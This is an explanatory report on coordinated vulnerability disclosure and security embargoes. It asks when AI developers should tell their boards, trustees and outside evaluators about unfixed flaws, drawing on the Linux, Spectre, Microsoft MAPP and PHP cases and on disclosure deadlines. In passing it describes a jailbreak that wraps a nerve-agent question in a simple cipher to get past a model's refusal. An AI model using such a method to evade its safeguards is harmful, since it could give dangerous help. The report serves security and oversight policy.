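# Security embargoes and what AI developers tell their overseers about unfixed flaws

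## How a security embargo works and who oversees AI developers

A security embargo is an agreement to keep a newly discovered software vulnerability secret for a limited time, so that the people who can repair it have a head start on those who would exploit it. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what it should prevent. Embargoes are part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later, at an agreed or fixed time. The law now requires CVD in many places. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists US civilian agencies, medical device companies and, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, software manufacturers among those that must have a CVD process.

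Companies that build AI models hold similar secrets. They learn of prompts that defeat their models' safeguards, weak points in the computers that store the models, and sometimes intruders. They also answer, to varying degrees, to people outside management whose job is to check on them. It is easy to confuse the question of when the public should learn of an unfixed flaw with the question of when these overseers should. CVD provides detailed guidance on when to tell the public but very little on when to tell overseers.

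### From discovery to installed fix

Suppose a security researcher testing a file-sharing program notices that a specially built file name makes the program expose other people's files. In CVD terms, she is the finder. The company that makes the program is the vendor, and the hospitals and law firms that run it are the users (security people often call them deployers), who have to install any repair themselves. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several vendors share the faulty code, she can ask for help from a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988.

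CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what happens next into phases. The researcher writes a private report with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the problem. An analyst at the vendor confirms that the flaw is real and ranks it against other pending work. Engineers write and test a patch, and the researcher may check that it fixes the flaw. The vendor then publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the remedy, and the researcher and the coordinator may publish their own. Finally, the hospitals and law firms install the patch. Some will do it that night and others will take months, and until they do, their machines will have a publicly known, unfixed flaw. Security people call this interval the patch gap.

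The embargo covers the time between the private report and the advisory. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which proposes a protocol for cases that involve many parties, describes an embargo as an informal agreement among the participants to withhold publication until some future point. It is not a contract, and anyone may decline or leave it. The main penalty for breaking an embargo is that others may refuse to work with the offender next time. Typically one party proposes an end date, and the other accepts it, rejects it, or accepts it and asks for longer.

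Householder's rules also require an embargo to have an exact end date and time, and participants may not keep extending it to put off publication indefinitely. Nobody should start an embargo once the flaw or working attack code is public, or once attackers are already using the flaw. If news of the flaw gets out during an embargo, the embargo ends immediately, and evidence of attacks is a strong reason to end it early. When an embargo ends, participants may publish but don't have to.

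Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, covers disclosure, meaning how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, revised in 2019, covers how the company handles a report internally, and CERT/CC adapted its own phases from that standard. Householder treats the two, together with a 2022 technical report on multi-party cases, as general norms to which a working protocol must add detail.

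### Why not publish at once, or never?

The argument for immediate publication is that users deserve to know about flaws in the software they run. But attackers read the same notice, and users often have no fix to install. A well-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used Java software that became public in December 2021. According to *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023), public discussion of how to mitigate the flaw led to attacks long before users had a formal notice or a fix.

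*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies the companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a restricted AI model to help secure their software. The paper cites earlier research showing that disclosing a flaw raises the frequency of attacks in the short run. Releasing a patch has the same effect, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw and exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

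Even with coordination, flaws are sometimes published before a fix is ready. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined flaws in Maven, a large collection of reusable Java components. About 82% of the flaws had been fixed in a new version of the component by the time the US National Vulnerability Database listed them. The other 106 had not, and projects that relied on the faulty components waited weeks to months for a fix.

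Indefinite secrecy fails too, because other people can find the same flaw. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reports on a dataset of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, of which 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody are unlikely to appear in such data, so the true rate may well be higher. Indefinite secrecy also removes pressure on the vendor to finish the repair and keeps users from taking precautions, such as switching off the affected feature.

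Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise that keeps a flaw secret for a limited time. For example, when CERT/CC acts as coordinator, it starts planning publication 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it has negotiated another date with the reporter (*An Overview of the Coordination Process*). Other organizations use 30 or 90 days.

### Six events and seventy histories

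Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed a model for judging whether a case went well. It reduces each case to six events and the order in which they happened.

| Event | What it means in the file-sharing case |
|---|---|
| Vendor aware (V) | The company knows of the flaw, from the researcher or by any other route |
| Fix ready (F) | A patch exists that would close the hole |
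| Fix deployed (D) | The hospitals and law firms have installed it |
| Public aware (P) | The existence of the flaw is public knowledge |
| Exploit public (X) | Someone has published the attack in enough detail for others to repeat it |
| Attacks observed (A) | There is evidence that someone has used the flaw against a victim |

The model treats the last two events separately because one often happens without the other. Many flaws with public attack code are never exploited in an attack, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* points out, and many attacks use unpublished code.

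The state of a case is the set of events that have happened so far. A vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and nobody can install a patch that does not exist, so V, F and D must happen in that order. This leaves four possible stages of repair. The other three events can each have happened or not, which gives eight combinations. The model therefore has 4 × 8 = 32 states, rather than the 64 it would have if all six events could happen in any order.

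The six events can occur in 720 different orders. Requiring V before F before D leaves 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* simplifies the model by assuming that a vendor immediately learns anything the public knows, and that publishing an exploit immediately makes the flaw public. These assumptions reduce the number of complete histories to 70.

Some of the 70 possible histories are much better for users than others. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists twelve preferences, each about the order of two events. Nine are for the vendor to know of the flaw, a fix to be ready and the fix to be installed before the public learns of the flaw, before an exploit is public and before attacks begin. Two more are for the public to learn of the flaw before an exploit is public and before attacks begin. The twelfth is for an exploit to be public before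 attacks begin, because attackers have a bigger advantage when they alone have the method. This preference is not a recommendation to publish exploits.

The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all twelve preferences. In the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, which satisfies none, attacks come first and the vendor learns of the flaw from the public. Many pairs of histories in between have no clear ranking, because each history satisfies some preference that the other fails.

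The model also says what to expect from luck alone. Suppose that at each step every event that could happen next is equally likely. The worst history then has a probability of 1 in 12 and the best 1 in 384, and a fix is ready before the public knows in only one case out of nine. Good outcomes are rare by default, so the interesting number is how far real cases beat chance. For any one preference, the model's measure of skill is:

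skill = (observed frequency − chance frequency) / (1 − chance frequency)

A skill score of zero means no better than luck, and a score of one means success every time. If a fix was ready before the flaw became public in five cases out of nine, for instance, the score would be one half.

Pauley and colleagues applied this to 63 vulnerabilities that they saw attackers try to exploit between March 2021 and March 2023, using a network of decoy servers on Amazon's cloud. Disclosure did better than chance, though worse than in an earlier dataset made up only of Microsoft products. CVD worked 56% of the time on a measure that scores each flaw as a success or a failure. When the researchers counted attack traffic instead, they found that existing filters could have stopped 95% of it. But the 95% figure treats the arrival of an updated filter, which recognizes and blocks a known attack, as an installed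 fix, and it assumes that sites update their filters automatically. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers tried to exploit, so it is weak evidence about the many that they ignore.

Two features of the model matter for AI. It records the order of events but not the time between them, so a patch released an hour before the flaw becomes public scores the same as one released a month before. It also works differently for software that runs on the vendor's own computers, as most commercial AI models do. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes that such a vendor can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, without telling anybody. The hospital in the example has to hear about the flaw to install the patch, but a chatbot's users have nothing to install, which removes one of the strongest practical reasons for publishing. Cattell and colleagues add that users of hosted models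 usually cannot see which version they are using, and cannot reproduce a problem once it is fixed. A flaw in a hosted model can therefore appear and be fixed without any outsider knowing, unless the developer chooses to tell someone.

### Three kinds of AI security flaw

A jailbreak is an input or method that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should block. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but answer in full when the user writes the question in a simple cipher. An infrastructure weakness is a vulnerability in the systems a developer uses to train, store, test or serve its models, such as a storage server that still accepts a former employee's password. A breach incident is an event in which a person or an AI agent gets past a security boundary. If an intruder uses the old password to copy a model's files, the developer has a breach incident as well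 as an infrastructure weakness.

Infrastructure weaknesses fit CVD best. They are ordinary software and configuration problems, and they usually have an owner and a definite repair.

Embargoes suit jailbreaks less well than ordinary software flaws. Developers expect models to make some mistakes, and Cattell and colleagues argue that reporting a single wrong answer is of little use, while an easily repeated way around a safeguard is well worth reporting. Fixing a jailbreak may mean retraining the model, which is slower and less certain than correcting a line of code, so it can be hard to say when a fix is ready. It can also be unclear who the vendor is. CERT/CC once published a note about a weakness shared by every classifier trained with gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, and found no obvious party to coordinate with. Some jailbreaks work on several companies'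 models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on to others by default, so the finder has to contact each developer separately.

Breaches differ in kind from flaws because something has already happened. Longpre and colleagues similarly distinguish a flaw, a set of conditions that might allow harm, from an incident, which has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. In the six-event model, a breach usually means that attacks have been observed, and Householder's rules then bar any new embargo on the flaw behind it. A developer may still have good reasons to keep quiet about a breach for a while, such as not alerting the intruder, but it cannot justify that silence with the usual argument for an embargo.

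### The overseers, and where CVD leaves them

An overseer is a person or body outside management that checks an AI developer. The most familiar is the board of directors, which can replace the chief executive and may have to decide whether to release a new model while a serious jailbreak remains unfixed. Some boards give this work to a safety committee, a small group of directors that reviews releases closely and may be able to delay them. A few companies also have a trust, a separate body with powers such as choosing directors. Its trustees might judge those directors differently if they knew that management had left a dangerous weakness unfixed for a year. Advisors usually have no vote, but they might urge a company to spend more on security before its next launch, though only if they know that its security is poor. Outside evaluators test models and report on how well the safeguards hold.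 An evaluator who has not heard about a working jailbreak may vouch for a safeguard that the developer knows is broken.

An embargo's end date depends on the progress of the repair, so it may come after overseers have to make a decision. For example, if a model launches in two weeks and the embargo on a jailbreak runs for three months, a committee that learns of the jailbreak when the public does can no longer delay the launch.

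The CVD rules were written for finders, vendors, coordinators and users, and give boards no explicit place. In the six-event model, the single event "vendor aware" has happened whether the person who knows is a junior engineer or the chair of the board. Householder's protocol deliberately leaves each organization's internal procedures alone, so each company decides whether its security team passes a report upward.

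The protocol offers a little more for trustees and evaluators, who are further outside the company. It says that vendors of affected software should take part in a case, and that coordinators may, as may other parties where "necessary and appropriate". Past examples include subject experts and government agencies with regulatory duties. Adding someone who accepts the embargo does not count as publication, so on this reading a developer could tell an overseer about an unfixed flaw without breaking the embargo. But the protocol also asks participants to involve as few people as the repair allows, which counts against including overseers, since they do not write patches.

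## Who is told before a fix exists

Some of the strictest written rules about who may know of an unfixed flaw come from Linux, the open-source operating system. Many organizations package their own versions of Linux, called distributions, and a flaw in a shared component can affect most of them at once. The distributions' security teams prepare fixes together on a private mailing list called linux-distros. Its 20 members include Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and the Linux teams at Amazon and Microsoft. The security project Openwall hosts the list and sets out its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

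### A list for people who write patches

To join Openwall's list, a distribution needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall reasons that early notice does little for users whose distribution is slow to ship fixes. The applicant must also have users outside its own organization and take on some of the list's work, such as testing patches. Someone already on the list, or an established outsider, must vouch for the person who will read the messages. The debate over each application is public. Organizations hold the memberships, but messages go only to named individuals, each with their own encryption key.

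An embargo on the list may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Whoever reports a flaw must propose a publication date in the first message. In 2012, according to a post on the oss-sec mailing list, an embargo could last up to 19 days if the report arrived on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could wait for a Monday or Tuesday. Anyone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has to tell the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix before telling the list.

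Members may tell a colleague about a flaw only if the colleague will help fix it for the distribution's users or, in rare and extreme cases, help protect the infrastructure most essential to those users' security. The colleague must first accept the same terms as the member. Nobody may tell the rest of the company or its customers about the flaw, or even hint at it, without the explicit approval of the person who reported it. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, confirmed that a company would break the policy by entering an embargoed flaw in a bug tracker that all its staff can read. A member that leaks information must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far it spread, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

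On a plain reading, these rules keep embargoed information from a member company's directors, who do neither of the two permitted jobs. But the rules cover only what a member learns through the list. When an AI developer finds a jailbreak in its own model or a security flaw in its own network, no outside list's rules apply, and the developer decides who needs to know.

Many security teams mark sensitive information with a simpler system, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it and released version 2.0 in August 2022. The sender labels the information to show how widely recipients may share it. TLP is a convention and has no legal force of its own.

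| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | Could a recipient at an AI company tell a director? |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | Only with the sender's permission |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the same organization who need to know | Yes, if the director needs to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Yes, if the director needs to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Yes |
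| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

FIRST's definition of AMBER allows more sharing than the linux-distros rule. It lets people share information to protect their organization and its clients and to prevent further harm, and a director about to vote on a release could reasonably claim to need it for those purposes. An outside evaluator is usually neither a member of the organization nor a client, and would need the sender's permission. Openwall describes its own terms as AMBER with the added restriction that a member may not tell the rest of its organization.

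### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known dispute over a need-to-know list concerns two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory. Meltdown let an ordinary program use those traces to read the operating system's memory. Spectre let an attacker trick other programs into revealing their own memory. Together, the flaws affected most of the world's computers and phones.

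Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Its normal deadline was 90 days. According to AMD's account to Congress, Google extended the deadline twice, eventually to January 9, 2018. Several academic teams found one or both flaws independently in the meantime.

The chipmakers could not repair everything themselves, so they told companies that make operating systems or run large cloud services about the flaws, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Intel also told some other customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2018 that these included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and that Intel had warned them before it warned the US government.

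Many others with machines to protect, including smaller cloud providers and the developers of OpenBSD, another open-source operating system, learned of the flaws from the news. The FreeBSD project heard only in late December. Debian, which runs on many servers, was not part of the process. Even those on the list could not always work together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said at a conference in August 2018 that Intel had forbidden Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical to talk to each other, so each began work on its own fix.

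The secret came out partly because Linux developers work in public. In late 2017 they rushed through a large change that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs, even though it reduced speed somewhat, and outsiders wondered why. On December 26 an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's chips from the change. He explained publicly that they did not make early, speculative accesses to protected memory, which strongly hinted that other chips did. *The Register* reported on January 2 that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. By January 3 outside researchers had used the public clues to reproduce an attack, and the companies published that day, six days earlier than planned.

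The coordinator CERT/CC had also not been told in advance. In its first public notice, it advised users to replace their processors, but it soon changed the advice to installing updates. With weeks to prepare, it might have spared users that confusion.

On January 24, 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when each company had told US-CERT (the government's cyber response team) and CERT/CC, and whether anyone had considered the effects on critical infrastructure and on companies that had not been told. Intel replied that it had not told the government before the flaws became public because it had no indication that anyone had exploited them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it had left the decision about telling the government to the chipmakers.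 At a Senate hearing in July, senators asked why Chinese companies had known before the U.S. government did.

Intel's answer follows the usual need-to-know logic. US-CERT could not have written the fix, and no attack required its help. There was also a reason for caution, since some government agencies collect unfixed flaws for their own use. But the government ran many affected computers and had to decide how to protect them. Telling only the people who write patches leaves out others who have decisions to make before the embargo ends, including company directors, whose position is much like US-CERT's.

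### What the kernel developers changed

In 2019 the Linux kernel developers adopted a written process for hardware flaws of this kind, described in the kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. Reports go to a security team of three people, who pick an initial group of experts and set up an encrypted mailing list for the case. The team is not a formal body and cannot sign nondisclosure agreements, so participants pledge to follow a memorandum of understanding instead. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to current and future cases.

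Much of the process seems to address Kroah-Hartman's complaints. The company that reports a flaw should list everyone else who knows or should know, so that experts at different firms can find each other. The response team can add an expert at any time. If the expert's employer is not already on the list, the reporting company has five working days to object and must have a compelling reason. If it doesn't respond, it is taken to consent. Intel would now have to justify keeping two distributions from talking to each other.

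Disclosure is still limited to people who develop the fix. Participants may not discuss the flaw outside the private list or test patches on their employers' shared computers. The process gives other users no advance warning, since everyone gets the fix at the same moment. In *Documentation*, a 2023 change to the text, Cook said that people had repeatedly misunderstood this point, and that list members should keep "total radio silence" during an embargo. The Linux Foundation's IT staff don't work on the fix, but they run the mail servers and could technically read the messages. Their employment contracts oblige them to keep quiet. The kernel developers accept that risk because the list could not operate without those staff.

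FIRST gives more general advice in its guidelines for multi-party disclosure, revised in 2020. The guidelines recommend building contacts before a crisis and bringing in a coordinator when a vendor cannot reach everyone affected. They also recommend preparing for an early leak, so that participants can publish useful guidance quickly if one happens. Like the kernel process, the guidelines are meant to limit exposure while still including organizations that need time to protect their users.

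### Leaks from Microsoft's partner program

Microsoft's list is larger and more commercial. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of flaws shortly before the monthly patches come out, so that they can write filters that detect attacks. The details can include proof-of-concept code, which is a working demonstration of the flaw and so is also very useful to an attacker.

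In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized data in it from his private report, and the code also contained what looked like a Microsoft case number. Microsoft runs a program that gives security companies details of flaws before it releases the fixes. In May it announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its nondisclosure agreement, and removed the company from the program.

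The evidence of a leak is weaker in the case of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. On February 23, 2021, Microsoft sent partners details of flaws in the servers, along with demonstration code. A wave of attacks began around February 28, two days before the patches, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled that code. Microsoft investigated but never publicly confirmed a leak. Other attackers had been using the flaws since early January, before Microsoft had notified any partner, so at least one group must have had another source or found the flaws itself.

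The 2025 case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, said that Microsoft had notified partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on July 7, the day before it released its patches. The patches were incomplete, and attackers later broke into hundreds of organizations. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether information had leaked from MAPP. Here too the timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove there was a leak.

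Microsoft nevertheless changed the program that summer. It stopped giving demonstration code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These companies remain in the program, but they now get only a general written description, and only when the patches are released. An AI developer can use the same approach with people who need to know that a flaw exists but have no use for the exploit.

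### PHP and OpenAI's five stages

A much larger group learned in 2026 of two unfixed flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing another problem. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. It also knew of no practical attack, and work stalled repeatedly.

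On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack with the same cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. The fix then became the foundation's top priority. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that, under one of the reforms that followed, a serious flaw with a stalled fix should now reach the foundation's leadership much sooner. Senior people may not be able to write the patch, but they can settle an argument about trade-offs or pay for more engineers, which is a practical reason to tell them about unfixed flaws.

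By October, close to 100 vendors were preparing for the release, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted in Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). The flaws stayed secret until October 20, two days before the planned release, when their official identification numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes one source of the leak, a forum user who had heard about the flaws from a contact and did not know of any embargo. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation brought the release forward a day, to October 21.

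Chainguard, which distributes secure software packages, released its fixed versions more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that the disclosure rules allowed early release in that case. Nils Adermann, the board member, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a successful attack. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon did record an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also dates the first attempts to October 17.

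OpenAI drew on this experience for a general plan, which it published on October 21 in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The plan covers critical flaws in software that many products share. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. The software's maintainers, with researchers and technical partners, confirm the flaw and build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
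2. Affected organizations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, and a security company might write filters.
3. The responders inform governments. For PHP these included the White House and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

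Whether an organization gets early access depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which may be a working exploit or a list of warning signs to look for in network logs. The responders reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, or delays in fixing it put users at greater risk.

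The plan includes governments, which were left out in 2017. None of its five stages includes the boards or outside evaluators of the companies involved, but two of its criteria would fit them well. A safety committee has a protective role and can act only if it is told before a launch. It is fair to ask whether its members can keep a secret, and companies can partly answer that with arithmetic.

### How much risk do three directors add?

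Suppose that each person who knows of a flaw has the same probability *p* of leaking it during the embargo, regardless of what the others do. The secret survives only if all *n* people keep it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 0.05%, a secret shared among 150 people has a 7.2% chance of leaking. The table shows how that chance changes when the company also tells three directors, assuming each is either as likely to leak as an engineer or ten times as likely.

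| People who already know | Without directors | With three equally discreet directors | With three directors at ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.2% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.40% | 1.7% |

These values of *p* are illustrative, but MAPP's record allows a very rough check on them. It has had one confirmed leak and two suspected ones in about 200 monthly rounds. With around 100 member companies, the leak rate would be roughly 0.015% per company per round, counting all three. But this figure leaves out any leak that nobody noticed, and the suspected cases may have been rediscoveries.

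Telling the less discreet directors adds almost the same risk of a leak to both lists, about 1.4 percentage points to the long one and 1.5 to the short one. A company that has told 150 people has already accepted a 7.2% chance of a leak to get the flaw repaired, so it is hard to see why another 1.4 points would be too much for a sound launch decision. When only five people have been told, adding the same directors makes a leak seven times as likely. The risk of a leak is therefore a weak argument against telling directors about widely known flaws and a stronger one for closely held flaws.

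The assumption that people leak independently is false, because leaks often cluster. In the PHP case, rumors came first, then the video, then Chainguard's early release, and each made the secret seem less worth keeping. For a given *p*, clustering makes the formula overstate the chance of at least one leak. If either everyone leaks or nobody does, telling 150 people is no riskier than telling one.

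A secret can also leak if an intruder breaks into the mailing list or bug tracker. Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening, however many people are on the list. The chance of a leak with the five-person list is then 5.2% rather than 0.25%, and adding the three less discreet directors raises it to 6.7%, an increase of about a quarter rather than sevenfold. The leak argument is therefore weak for a company with poorly protected systems, even when few people know. However, briefing directors on personal devices or through a less secure channel might increase the chance of a break-in.

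Another reason for secrecy is that more people often know about a flaw than are on the list, as the PHP forum post showed. If each of the three directors told two assistants who were just as likely to leak, the risk for the five-person list would rise from 1.7% to 4.6%. A rule against passing the briefing on, like the one linux-distros prefers for colleagues, would reduce this risk more than leaving out one of the directors.

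The risk of a leak also grows with the length of the embargo. Suppose each person has a 0.05% chance of leaking in two weeks, the maximum embargo on linux-distros. If 150 people have to keep a secret for 30 weeks, about as long as the Spectre and Meltdown embargo lasted, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that at least one of them leaks it. Ending that embargo two weeks sooner would lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. Telling three equally discreet directors at the start would raise it by less than one point, but telling three directors who were each ten times as likely to leak as the others would raise it by more than six.

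When only a handful of people know about a flaw, a company has good reason to tell one or two directors rather than the whole board, and to give them a redacted briefing without exploit details. But even a redacted briefing can still help someone find the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) says that advance notice of a security release should never mention the affected component, the symptom or the versions. Even a notice without those details may reveal too much now that AI models can search for flaws. By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on October 16 only that something was coming in PHP, and Chainguard found the flaw that night with an AI model and a basic prompt.

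## How disclosure deadlines are set

If an embargo lasts until the vendor has a fix, the vendor controls how long it lasts. A vendor with other priorities can keep asking for more time, and the finder can only agree or publish against its wishes. A disclosure deadline removes that control because the finder announces at the start that she will publish on a certain date, whether or not a patch exists. The vendor still decides how many engineers to put on the repair, but it can no longer extend the embargo if the repair is slow.

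The coordinator CERT/CC adopted its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* on October 9, 2000 (CERT/CC 2000). Under the policy, it publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if the affected vendors have no patch or workaround. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organization and doubts that a shorter period would help. One reason it does not wait for a fix is that, without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

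Deadlines cause the most friction when they fall just before a patch. On January 11, 2015, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft planned to fix it. According to eWeek, the team did the same to Apple less than two weeks later. Project Zero later added a grace period for vendors about to release a fix, but abolished it in November 2026.

### Project Zero's "Full 90"

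From 2021, Project Zero's "90+30" policy gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule, "Full 90", in *Policy and Disclosure*. Under this rule, Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after it reports the flaw, regardless of when the patch comes out. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

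The new rule is stricter than the old one for slow vendors and more lenient for fast ones. If a vendor patched on day 80, the details used to come out on day 110, and if it patched on day 20, they came out on day 50. In both cases, they now come out on day 90. Each day sooner that a vendor patches therefore gives its users another day to install the patch before the details come out.

Project Zero has three standard exceptions. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's general disclosure policy applies instead. If someone else has published the details, Project Zero may publish them too. It will also publish early if the vendor asks. The team occasionally makes other exceptions for special cases, such as Spectre and Meltdown, and Silvanovich expects it to keep doing so.

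Silvanovich mainly argues that AI has made secrecy less useful. Several parties, including malicious ones, are now more likely to find the same flaw. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the old 30-day wait may only create a false sense of secrecy. In addition, the team no longer has time to negotiate over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

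Project Zero's publication deadline doesn't depend on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, partly because agreeing on that often took several messages with the vendor, especially when the code ran on the vendor's own servers. It is harder to tell whether a flaw is fixed when the vendor temporarily switches off a feature instead of patching it. Project Zero will still track fixes and tell vendors when one is missing.

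There is a different reason why the deadline doesn't depend on severity. Attackers can do more damage with a severe flaw than with a minor one, but they are no more likely to find it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor flaw until later, but Silvanovich regards that as the vendor's decision about what risks its users should bear. Project Zero can also ignore severity more easily than most finders can, because it only reports flaws with a substantial security impact.

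Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports, and they raised three objections:

- An immediate change would give attackers unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their repair processes.
- Vendors would put flaws with a deadline ahead of more severe flaws without one.
- Vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

The gradual schedule is a reasonable answer to the first and third objections but does much less to address the second. A 30-day deadline on an outsider's report can still pull engineers away from a worse flaw that the vendor found itself and that has no deadline.

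### Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers now find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, so they need deadlines too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports on or after January 1, 2027. The company gives much the same reason as Project Zero, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

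Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the full rules. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic also allows more time for unusually complex repairs. If attackers are using the flaw, the target is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the original period runs out.

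The security company VulnCheck criticized an earlier version of this policy for its many exceptions and for an apparent contradiction that remains in the current version. Anthropic aims to share details when the deadline arrives or a patch comes out, whichever is first, but it also generally waits 30 days (previously 45) after a patch before publishing full technical details. These statements are consistent only if the details it shares first leave out most of what an attacker would want.

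A deadline stops the vendor from prolonging the secrecy, but the finder can still let the deadline pass, as Anthropic has also done. When it announced the shorter periods, it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

OpenAI sets no deadline. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes its timelines as "open-ended by default", because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair well. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, there is credible evidence of attacks, the vendor can't be reached or has not acted diligently, or the law requires publication. These conditions give OpenAI some leverage over a vendor that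 does nothing, but a vendor that keeps making slow progress faces no deadline.

| Organization | Normal period | If attackers are using the flaw | Can the period be extended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably shorter | Yes, for especially hard repairs |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Google's general policy applies | Only in rare cases |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | Usually by 14 days, or by 7 during attacks |
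| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | No fixed period to extend |

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The case for a short deadline depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the flaw while it is secret. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of this likelihood.

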